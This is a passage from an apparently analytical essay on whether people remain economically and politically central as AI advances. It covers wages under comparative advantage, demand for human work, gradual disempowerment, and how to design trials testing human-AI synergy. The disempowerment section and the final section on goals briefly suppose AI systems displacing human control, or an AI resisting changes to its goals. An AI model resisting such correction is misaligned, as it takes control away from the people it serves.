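| A person's time | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The AI is 100 times as productive at reports and 25 times as productive at repairs, so the person should do repairs. Her two repairs free up 0.04 computing hours (2 ÷ 50), which is enough for the AI to write four reports. If she wrote reports herself, she would finish only one.

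She therefore has a useful role no matter how good the AI is. But if computing costs $1 an hour, the 0.04 hours she saves are worth 4 cents, and nobody will pay her more than that because the AI could do both repairs for the same total cost. She can earn at most 32 cents in an eight-hour day. If managing her costs more than 4 cents an hour, a company would lose money by employing her even if she worked for nothing.

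Four cents still pays for two repairs or four reports, whereas an hour of her own work produces only one report. But she also has to pay for housing and food, which require land and energy that data centres may also need. If those prices do not fall as far as her wage, she may be unable to live on it. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage over tractors in something, but that work was not worth the cost of feeding them. Her role also gives her no bargaining power, since her employer could replace a day of her work for 32 cents if she went on strike.

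The result changes if computing is scarce. If other uses of computing are so valuable that it costs $1,000 an hour, her two repairs are worth up to $40. A shortage of robots would also help her. Suppose each repair needs a robot that costs $30 an hour and does three repairs in that time. The robot then adds $10 to the cost of each repair, so her hour is worth about $20 even if computing costs only $1 an hour. She would lose most of that if robots became cheap.

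The economist Noah Smith made a similar point in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. When many readers took him to mean that comparative advantage guarantees people good jobs, he replied that he had only called such a future possible.

### The last human step

Some economists expect people's work to become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around it, because a necessary step that still needs a person becomes a bottleneck that holds up the others. Suppose patients will pay $50 for a vaccination, and a nurse can inject 20 people an hour. If everything else costs $45 per patient, $5 is left for the injection, or $100 for an hour of the nurse's time. If AI cuts the other costs to $1, $49 is left, or $980 an hour, and nurses can claim much of it as long as there are too few of them.

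A wage of $980 an hour also creates a strong incentive to build a robot that gives injections. Once a robot can do it for $1 a patient, an hour of the nurse's work is worth at most $20.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled where this process ends. He assumed that computing, which in his model includes the machines and energy for physical work, will eventually be able to do every job, and that its supply will keep growing. He classed work as "bottleneck" if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, and "supplementary" if it doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, delivering goods and doing science, while supplementary work, he suggested, might include crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics.

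In the model, computing eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. Comparative advantage might seem to rule this out by leaving some essential jobs entirely to people. But suppose people made all the deliveries. The number of deliveries would stay about the same while everything else grew, so an extra delivery would become more and more valuable, until it paid to use computing for deliveries as well. From then on, a person's work is worth whatever computing it saves:

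hourly wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to do an hour of her work

In the repair example this is $1 × 0.04, or 4 cents. The wage is lower still for supplementary work that companies leave to people, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate that work too.

The model's prediction for pay is less gloomy than the repair example suggests. If computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up at least as high as before AI, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, though he expects AI to increase the supply of both. Some workers can also lose badly even if total wages rise. When the only obstacle to automating a job is that nobody yet knows how, the last people doing it may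 earn a large premium and then suddenly lose it, like the nurse.

Even if wages hold up, they shrink towards zero as a share of all income, because computing keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, that all computers together now perform about 10²¹, and that they could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. On these figures, the world's brains still have about 100,000 times the computing power of its computers, or more. But wages could reach their ceiling much sooner than that gap suggests, because a program may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for long division.

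Restrepo's title refers to what he thinks people would lose besides money. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, he writes, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that can do all economically valuable work.)

### How long could joint work last?

Restrepo's model does not predict when any of this will happen. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, expects people and AI to keep working together for another ten to twenty years.

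Krier argues that AI will spread through the economy unevenly, much as trade and immigration bring in new workers, rather than replace everyone at once. Before a capable model is useful in a job, somebody has to adapt it to local laws and customs, reorganise the work around it and, for physical jobs, supply robots. People also keep finding new things to want. Krier thinks people will keep a comparative advantage as long as a person with AI does even slightly better than AI alone. He expects joint work to end only when people get in the way, computing is abundant, the bottlenecks are gone and nobody wants anything from a person.

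Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called this an unusually good case and largely accepted the timescale. But he thinks most jobs could disappear well before Krier's last condition is met, since a little demand for human company would not employ everybody. Involving people, who are slower than AI, is also expensive, and a company might need very few of them. New wants create jobs for people only if people are good enough at satisfying them, and AI may learn a new job before a dismissed worker finishes retraining for it. He therefore expects that if joint work lasts twenty years, unemployment will rise steadily during the second ten.

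His objection about cost seems right. Krier's test is whether a person adds anything at all, but in many of the experiments described earlier, people made the AI's results worse. Where people do help, the gain still has to outweigh their wages and the delay they add. Krier's argument is stronger for physical and local work, which those experiments hardly covered.

Krier and Mowshowitz both think it is too early for governments to intervene to protect jobs. They disagree more about whom the economy would serve. Krier assumes that even an economy run by AI would keep producing what people want. Mowshowitz replies that nobody has explained why it would, and he expects people to lose control by default if sufficiently capable AI operates freely in the economy.

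### Work that has to be human

Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a "human touch". He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. Parents probably would not, because they mainly want the child to get well. But a grandmother who wants her grandson to play the piano at her birthday would not accept a better pianist or a machine instead. If buyers specifically want a person, no amount of computing can replace one, and Restrepo's ceiling on wages does not apply.

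In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas expects this kind of demand to support a large part of the economy. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and now under 2 per cent do. As machines made food cheap, people spent more of their money on other things. Imas thinks that as AI makes other goods cheap, people will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of what customers pay for. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, waiters and performers, and related categories already employ nearly 50 million people in the US. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for categories such as eating out, entertainment and education. Imas also notes that Starbucks decided it had automated too much and is hiring more baristas.

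Imas says part of the attraction is having what others cannot. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent but an AI-made one by only 21 per cent, apparently because people feel that an AI could always make another.

Philip Trammell, another economist, replied beneath the essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers, presumably because inventors kept giving them new things to buy. AI may speed up such inventions. His argument is a serious problem for any prediction based on what billionaires buy today, though it works better for concerts than for nursing or teaching, where one person can look after only so many others at a time. Critics sometimes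 overstate Imas's claim. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall but expects it to remain substantial.

### Do buyers pay more for human work?

*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9 per cent of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. The results of experiments with real payments are less encouraging.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. They told half the readers that it was by AI and let the rest assume it was Brown's. Those told about the AI rated the story lower, especially for authenticity. But when asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, or how many minutes of typing they would do for it, the two groups offered nearly the same amounts. This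 was true even of the 37 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing. People might behave differently when choosing a new book to read or a present for somebody else.

In music, by contrast, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found that listeners liked AI-generated songs better than human ones, but were less willing to pay for a song once they knew AI had made it. The drop came mainly from pop listeners. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, labeling songs as AI-generated had not lowered their ratings. Perhaps pop fans care more than dance music fans about who is singing.

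*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the most direct test of the market value of a human contribution. People designed simple computer games with an AI coding agent, so each person and agent formed a joint system. For comparison, a language model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent but could not try the game and improve it. Buyers then offered real money to play each game for at least a minute instead of a basic version.

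In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games by the AI and 37 cents for games by the joint systems. Games by professionals in creative jobs, including game developers, also did worse than the AI's. Both groups of designers had expected to beat the AI. Telling buyers who had designed a game made no clear difference. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents when they did not know and 6.0 cents when they did.

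Here people and AI together did worse than AI alone on a matter of taste, where people are supposed to have the advantage. But the games were tiny, and nobody had any reason to admire their designers, who were strangers. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves question how far the result extends to books or music by famous creators.

Using AI may also reduce the value of a person's own work. According to Columbia Business School, participants in experiments by a researcher named Horton valued art labelled as a collaboration with AI less than human-made art, but more than art by AI alone. They valued the human label only when the experiment mentioned AI. An artist might therefore earn more by working without AI, if buyers believe that she did.

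### When nobody can tell the difference

Buyers in the games experiment could not have checked the labels. They estimated a 59 per cent chance that a person had designed the AI's games and a 58 per cent chance for the others.

People may even credit humans with AI work they enjoy. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), 9,152 people looked at pictures by people and by AI. They were 22 percentage points more likely to think their favourite picture was human-made than their other answers and the picture's general appearance would predict. Yet AI pictures were slightly over-represented among the favourites. Someone who dislikes AI art could therefore enjoy it without realising that AI made it.

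Artists would suffer if buyers could not tell handmade work from machine-made work. Suppose a potter needs $40 to make a bowl by hand. Buyers would pay $50 for a handmade bowl and $10 for an identical one from a machine. If buyers know that half of the bowls sold as handmade are fakes, but can't tell which, a bowl is worth only $30 to them on average. The potter cannot sell at that price and closes her workshop, even though some buyers would gladly have paid $50 for a bowl they knew was handmade. A reliable certificate would solve the problem, but somebody would have to inspect the workshops.

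Live performance, sport and personal care have the advantage that customers can see who is doing the work. Spectators want to see what people can do, even though a motorbike would win any marathon and a phone would beat the world chess champion. But these activities differ greatly in how many jobs they offer, because millions can watch the same final while a carer can look after only a few people. The carer's wage also depends on whether her patients have money. If most income goes to the owners of computing, she will need to work for those owners or for patients whom the government supports.

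Such work can make people indispensable without putting them in charge of anything. For example, a household may insist on having a human butler but never consult him about its decisions.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their societies because institutions stopped needing them, even if no AI rebelled. They called this gradual disempowerment.

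Voters and customers influence institutions through their choices, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions also serve people because they depend on people. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. A company has to treat its staff well enough to keep them. Rulers need soldiers who will obey, and the coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI supplied the revenue, the work and the armed force, all these reasons would weaken together.

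Each step could look sensible to whoever took it. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One keeps people in charge of its important decisions and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the other leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 30 per cent. After ten years the second company is more than twice as big as the first. It can then spend more on lobbying for laws that suit companies like itself, and a government that depends on its taxes has good reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people's loss of influence could become permanent.

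Critics answer that people with loyal AI systems would foresee this and could ask those systems how to prevent it. Shareholders already direct companies without working in them. This objection is strong if everyone has such an AI and some property for it to defend, but people who own nothing would have little to bargain with, even with good advice. It is also weaker when companies are competing, because each company's AI adviser might warn that the race is bad for everybody and still recommend staying in it.

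Some groups keep their influence even though the economy doesn't need their work. Pensioners produce little for the market, but governments hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to be old one day and so have their own reason to protect pensions. Norway is also an encouraging case, because it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and its government kept answering to citizens after the oil money arrived. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither its citizens' work nor their taxes. Several monarchies on the Persian Gulf give their citizens generous benefits and very little say in government, though political scientists dispute how much of that is due to oil.

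These cases suggest that people have influence partly because others depend on them, and that it matters whether their other sources of influence are in place before that dependence ends. Even if people have a right to make decisions regardless of how much they produce, somebody has to enforce it. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing through a universal payment, or treating computing as a public resource like land. Neither would by itself give people a say. A government could stop the payment, and recipients who no longer worked could not threaten to strike. Voting shares in the computing would give people more power, as long as the courts and the police still answered to them.

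## What evidence would support a claim that people remain central?

Nobody can yet test whether voting shares in computing would keep people powerful once the economy had stopped needing their work. Other claims about centrality are easier to test, but people usually state them too vaguely for any result to count for or against them. Anyone who wants to judge such a claim can take four steps:

1. Restate it so that it names a task, the people, an AI system, a sense of "central" and a period.
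2. Decide what kind of evidence that sense calls for.
3. Say in advance what result would show the claim to be false.
4. If the claim covers AI systems that do not exist yet, give a reason why the person's contribution would survive their arrival.

### Restating the claim

The claim "Pharmacists remain central to safe prescribing" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "In 2027, high-street pharmacists who check prescriptions with a named AI model will let through fewer dangerous ones than the model would alone."

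*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has a similar template for trials that randomly assign people to conditions, with blanks for the population and task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect, the comparison and the study period. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond what the study showed.

The period a claim covers is easy to overlook. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run trials of how AI affects human performance. One complained that researchers often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. The pharmacists might do better over time if they learn where the model goes wrong, or worse if they stop looking for its errors.

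### Evidence for each sense

| Sense | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | An experiment in which the joint system beats the AI alone | Pharmacists do better with AI than without it |
| Aims | Changing what people want, and nothing else, changes what the system does | People wrote the original instructions |
| Authority | A moral or legal argument that the decision is theirs, and proof that they can refuse in practice | A person signs every decision |

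Authority requires both the power to act and the right to do so. A hacker may be able to shut down a hospital's computers but has no right to. An official may have the right to reject a decision but no time to read it. The tests described for the loan officer can show whether someone has the power to refuse, but no experiment can show that she ought to have it.

### An experiment with five arms

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to know whether its pharmacists improve on an AI that looks for wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations. Each prescription goes through five separate checks, called arms.

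| Arm | What the chain learns |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | How it would manage without the AI |
| AI alone | The result that a pharmacist has to improve on |
| Pharmacist with AI | What the joint system achieves |
| AI with a second AI | Whether another company's model would help as much as a person |
| AI with extra computing of equal cost | Whether the pharmacist's wages would buy more safety if spent on the AI |

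The chain's usual check still decides what the customer receives, so nobody's safety depends on the experiment. Afterwards, specialists judge every prescription on which the five arms gave different results, without knowing which arm flagged it. They can skip the rest, because a danger that all five arms missed would not change the comparison.

For the last arm, say a pharmacist costs $60 an hour and takes three minutes, or $3 a prescription. If one run of the AI costs 5 cents, the same money buys 60 more runs. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested several ways of using extra runs, such as having a model criticise and rewrite its answer, pick the best of several attempts or debate with copies of itself. None reliably beat spending the same amount on asking the question repeatedly and taking the most common answer, and ten of the 36 comparisons were reliably worse. The models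 were tiny by current standards and the questions were all mathematics, so the ranking may not hold for the chain's AI. The chain should try several methods on practice cases and use the best one in this arm, because a weak method would make the pharmacist look more useful than they are.

One of those methods let the model retry only if it judged its own answer wrong. The smallest model approved every answer and so never retried, but nobody could have told this from its score. A pharmacist could also stop checking without anyone noticing, so the chain should record how often she changes the AI's decision.

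Other details also affect the result:

- **Information.** A pharmacist can ask a customer what else he takes, or ring his doctor, so she must be able to do so in the trial. If the AI could send the customer a question in normal use, it should be able to do that too.
- **Time.** Pharmacists should have the usual three minutes and the usual queue.
- **Feedback.** They should find out which of their decisions were right. Withholding this from a random half of them would supply the comparison that Berger and colleagues lacked.
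- **Staff.** The pharmacists should be the ones who would do the job, not volunteers from a teaching hospital.

The arm without AI may be the hardest to staff. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that a follow-up experiment on programmers' productivity had become unreliable because more programmers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who still take part may be the ones who gain least from AI. The chain could make unaided shifts part of the job and count the refusals, but it would also have to make sure that nobody secretly used a chatbot during those shifts.

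Supporting the claim would also require repeating the experiment with each new model. *AI RCTs Are Booming*, a note from the Center for Global Development, looked at 741 planned trials involving AI. They last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models. After a biology trial, METR (2026) recommended running such trials every six months if possible.

The chain should keep the model fixed during each round and use new prescriptions every time, in case the old ones are in a model's training data. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* avoided this problem by using crowdfunding campaigns that were still running, so no model could have seen the results. Running the old model on the new prescriptions as well would show whether the AI had improved or the prescriptions had become easier.

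### Why rare errors need so many cases

Suppose the AI alone lets through one dangerous prescription in 1,000, and adding a pharmacist would halve that rate. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* prescriptions is (1 − error rate)ⁿ. For 520 prescriptions, this is 59 per cent for the AI alone and 77 per cent for the joint system. An error-free result is only 1.3 times as likely with the pharmacist, so it proves little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same figures to make this point.

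The trial has to run long enough to count enough errors to detect the improvement. In 10,000 prescriptions, the AI alone would make about 10 errors and the joint system about 5. But the number of rare events typically varies by chance by about its square root, so the difference of 5 would itself vary by about √(10 + 5), or about 4.

Researchers therefore settle two risks in advance, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) does for tests of AI systems. Common choices are a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that is not real and a 20 per cent risk of missing one that is. The expected difference then has to be about 2.8 times the chance variation. That takes about 47 errors by the AI alone against 23.5 by the joint system:

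23.5 ÷ √(47 + 23.5) ≈ 2.8

| Serious errors by the AI alone | Prescriptions needed in each arm to detect a halving |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 430 |
| 1 in 100 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 470,000 |

At an error rate of one in 1,000, each arm with a pharmacist would take 2,350 hours of her time. The 2026 guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.5 per cent for new claims instead of the usual 5, which would raise the number of prescriptions per arm from 47,000 to about 80,000. Far fewer would be needed if every arm used the same prescriptions. If the pharmacist corrected half of the AI's errors and never added one, about 16,000 would be enough at the 5 per cent threshold.

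Most trials are far smaller. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. If each of them judged 30 cases, an AI that made one serious error per 1,000 cases would make about three in the whole study.

Researchers can also mistake the effect of a small sample for a discovery. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models respond when their tools occasionally fail. At the three lowest failure rates, its first analysis had too few trials to include any failures. On a graph, this would have looked just like the sharp change in behaviour the study predicted.

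Planting errors is a cheaper way for a pharmacy chain to find out how many a pharmacist catches. The chain would still need a large sample of ordinary prescriptions to find out how often the AI makes such errors by itself.

### When nobody could have found the right answer

Participants can also do badly because the experimenters never told them what they needed to know. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives an invented example in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts delays and is right 80 per cent of the time. Participants lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one, but nobody tells them how often flights are delayed. They also see the AI's "confidence", but it is explained too vaguely to make up for the missing delay rate.

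Suppose, leaving the confidence aside, that the AI is right about 80 per cent of delayed flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones, and that it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are delayed, the prediction is right 80 per cent of the time, and the participant should not book. If only 10 in 100 are delayed, the AI flags 8 of those and 18 of the 90 punctual ones, so only 8 of the 26 flagged flights are delayed, and she should book. Without knowing how common delays are, even a perfectly rational participant cannot work out the best answer. A researcher who accused her of over-reliance for following the AI would be blaming her for a fault in the experiment.

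This seems to be common. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information in even one condition. In 25, the researchers judged participants by a different rule from the one they had used to reward them.

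A randomised study with this fault can still show that people did better or worse with an AI than without it, but not that they made poor use of what they knew. The pharmacy chain should therefore tell its pharmacists how often the AI is wrong, how common dangerous prescriptions are and how it weighs a missed danger against a false alarm. It should then compare their results with the best anyone could achieve with that information.

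### What synergy can justify

If pharmacists with AI do better in the trial than either alone, what may a customer conclude? Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) take up this question in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, where "complementarity" means synergy. Nobody can measure synergy for a customer's current prescription without already knowing the right answer. They argue that past synergy is evidence that the joint system is reliable, but is not what makes it reliable.

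A joint system can be reliable without synergy. If the AI never made a mistake, a pharmacist who always accepted its answer would be right every time but could not improve on it. A system with synergy can still be unreliable. A person who is right 40 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 45 per cent might reach 50 per cent together, which is too unreliable for prescriptions. An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group, for example if pharmacists prevented 30 errors in adults' prescriptions but added 10 in children's.

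Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report what it takes to achieve synergy. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-comparison program usually agree, and the examiner's extra work improves the results only slightly while court cases pile up. The pharmacists in the trial cost $6,000 for each error they prevent, by the same calculation as for the AI agent that waits for approval.

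They advise regulators not to require synergy, because organisations would focus on beating the better party's score and neglect everything else. They say regulators should also look at how an organisation trains its staff, monitors errors and handles updates to the AI. The advice is sensible, but without a rule for weighing such evidence, two regulators could look at the same pharmacy and disagree. It also gives little support to the claim that people remain central, because a pharmacist who always agrees with a perfect AI is part of a very reliable system but adds nothing to its accuracy.

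### Claims about AI that does not exist yet

Extending a trend is a common but risky way to defend a claim about the future, as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows. The study gave 20 models and 24 human experts research problems in AI. Each chose which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best experts to reach the same results, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much.

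The leading models' efficiency on this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Over a year, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 1.8 and the second by 16, so a forecast made in November 2025 would have been far too low. But the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, did not start improving faster. The same experiment therefore supports two very different forecasts, depending on the measure.

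A reason why people are needed can be stronger evidence than a trend, because we can check whether the reason would still hold if the AI were far more capable. If people are needed because models lose track of long tasks, a better model could remove that need. A defendant's right to question a witness would still require the witness, because even an AI that could predict every answer would not be the person who saw the robbery.

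Many reasons fall between these two. A pharmacist may know that a regular customer drinks heavily, and greater intelligence alone would not give a model this information. But the pharmacy chain could put it in the customer's notes, or the AI could ask him. Anyone who relies on this reason has to explain what would keep the information from the AI, such as a privacy law or customers' reluctance to tell a machine, and either of those could change.

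### "Doctors must check AI diagnoses"

"Must" could mean that checking prevents harm or that patients are entitled to it. A testable version of the first is: "In 2027, among adults who come to emergency departments with chest pain, having a doctor review a named model's diagnosis will reduce missed heart attacks, compared with the model alone and with extra computing of equal cost." This claim still lacks:

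- a trial with both comparisons, on real patients whom the doctor and the AI can each question;
- enough patients, which would mean about 23,500 in each arm to detect a halving if the AI missed one heart attack in 500 patients;
- a count of the patients harmed because a doctor overturned a correct diagnosis;
- results from doctors who have used the AI for years, under a normal workload;
- a repeat with each new model.

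The opposite claim, that doctors should stop checking the AI's output, also lacks this evidence, and hospitals have to decide before it is available. Keeping the check seems a reasonable precaution where a missed diagnosis could kill a patient, and recording every disagreement between doctors and the AI would supply part of the missing evidence.

In the second sense, the claim that people remain central needs an argument that patients are entitled to have a doctor make the decision. Their right to refuse treatment does not establish this, because they could exercise that right just as well after hearing the AI's diagnosis. Even if the argument succeeded, hospitals would still have to show that their doctors had the time and authority to reject the AI's diagnosis.

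### "People will always supply the goals"

On one reading, this claim could hardly turn out false. If a goal counts as human whenever it can be traced back to some person's instruction, then an AI still running in 2300 on one sentence from its developers would qualify, whatever it was doing by then. A riskier version is: "Until 2035, whenever a city's residents change their minds about what its AI-run buses are for, the service will change to match within a year." This still lacks:

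- tests that change only the residents' wishes, including in ways that cost the operator money;
- a rule for whose wishes count when residents disagree;
- evidence that the wishes began with the residents, and not with an AI they had asked what a bus service should be for;
- proof that they could still change the goals if the operator, or the AI itself, resisted.

The experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn is no help here, because the researchers chose the problems.

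The claim that people will always supply the goals also needs a reason that would hold for any future AI. The best candidate is the moral argument that people are entitled to decide what their own lives and cities are for, however capable AI becomes. That is a good reason to think people *should* always supply the goals, but it does not show that they will. In 1800, for example, almost no women could vote, although they had as good a claim to the vote as they did in 1950.
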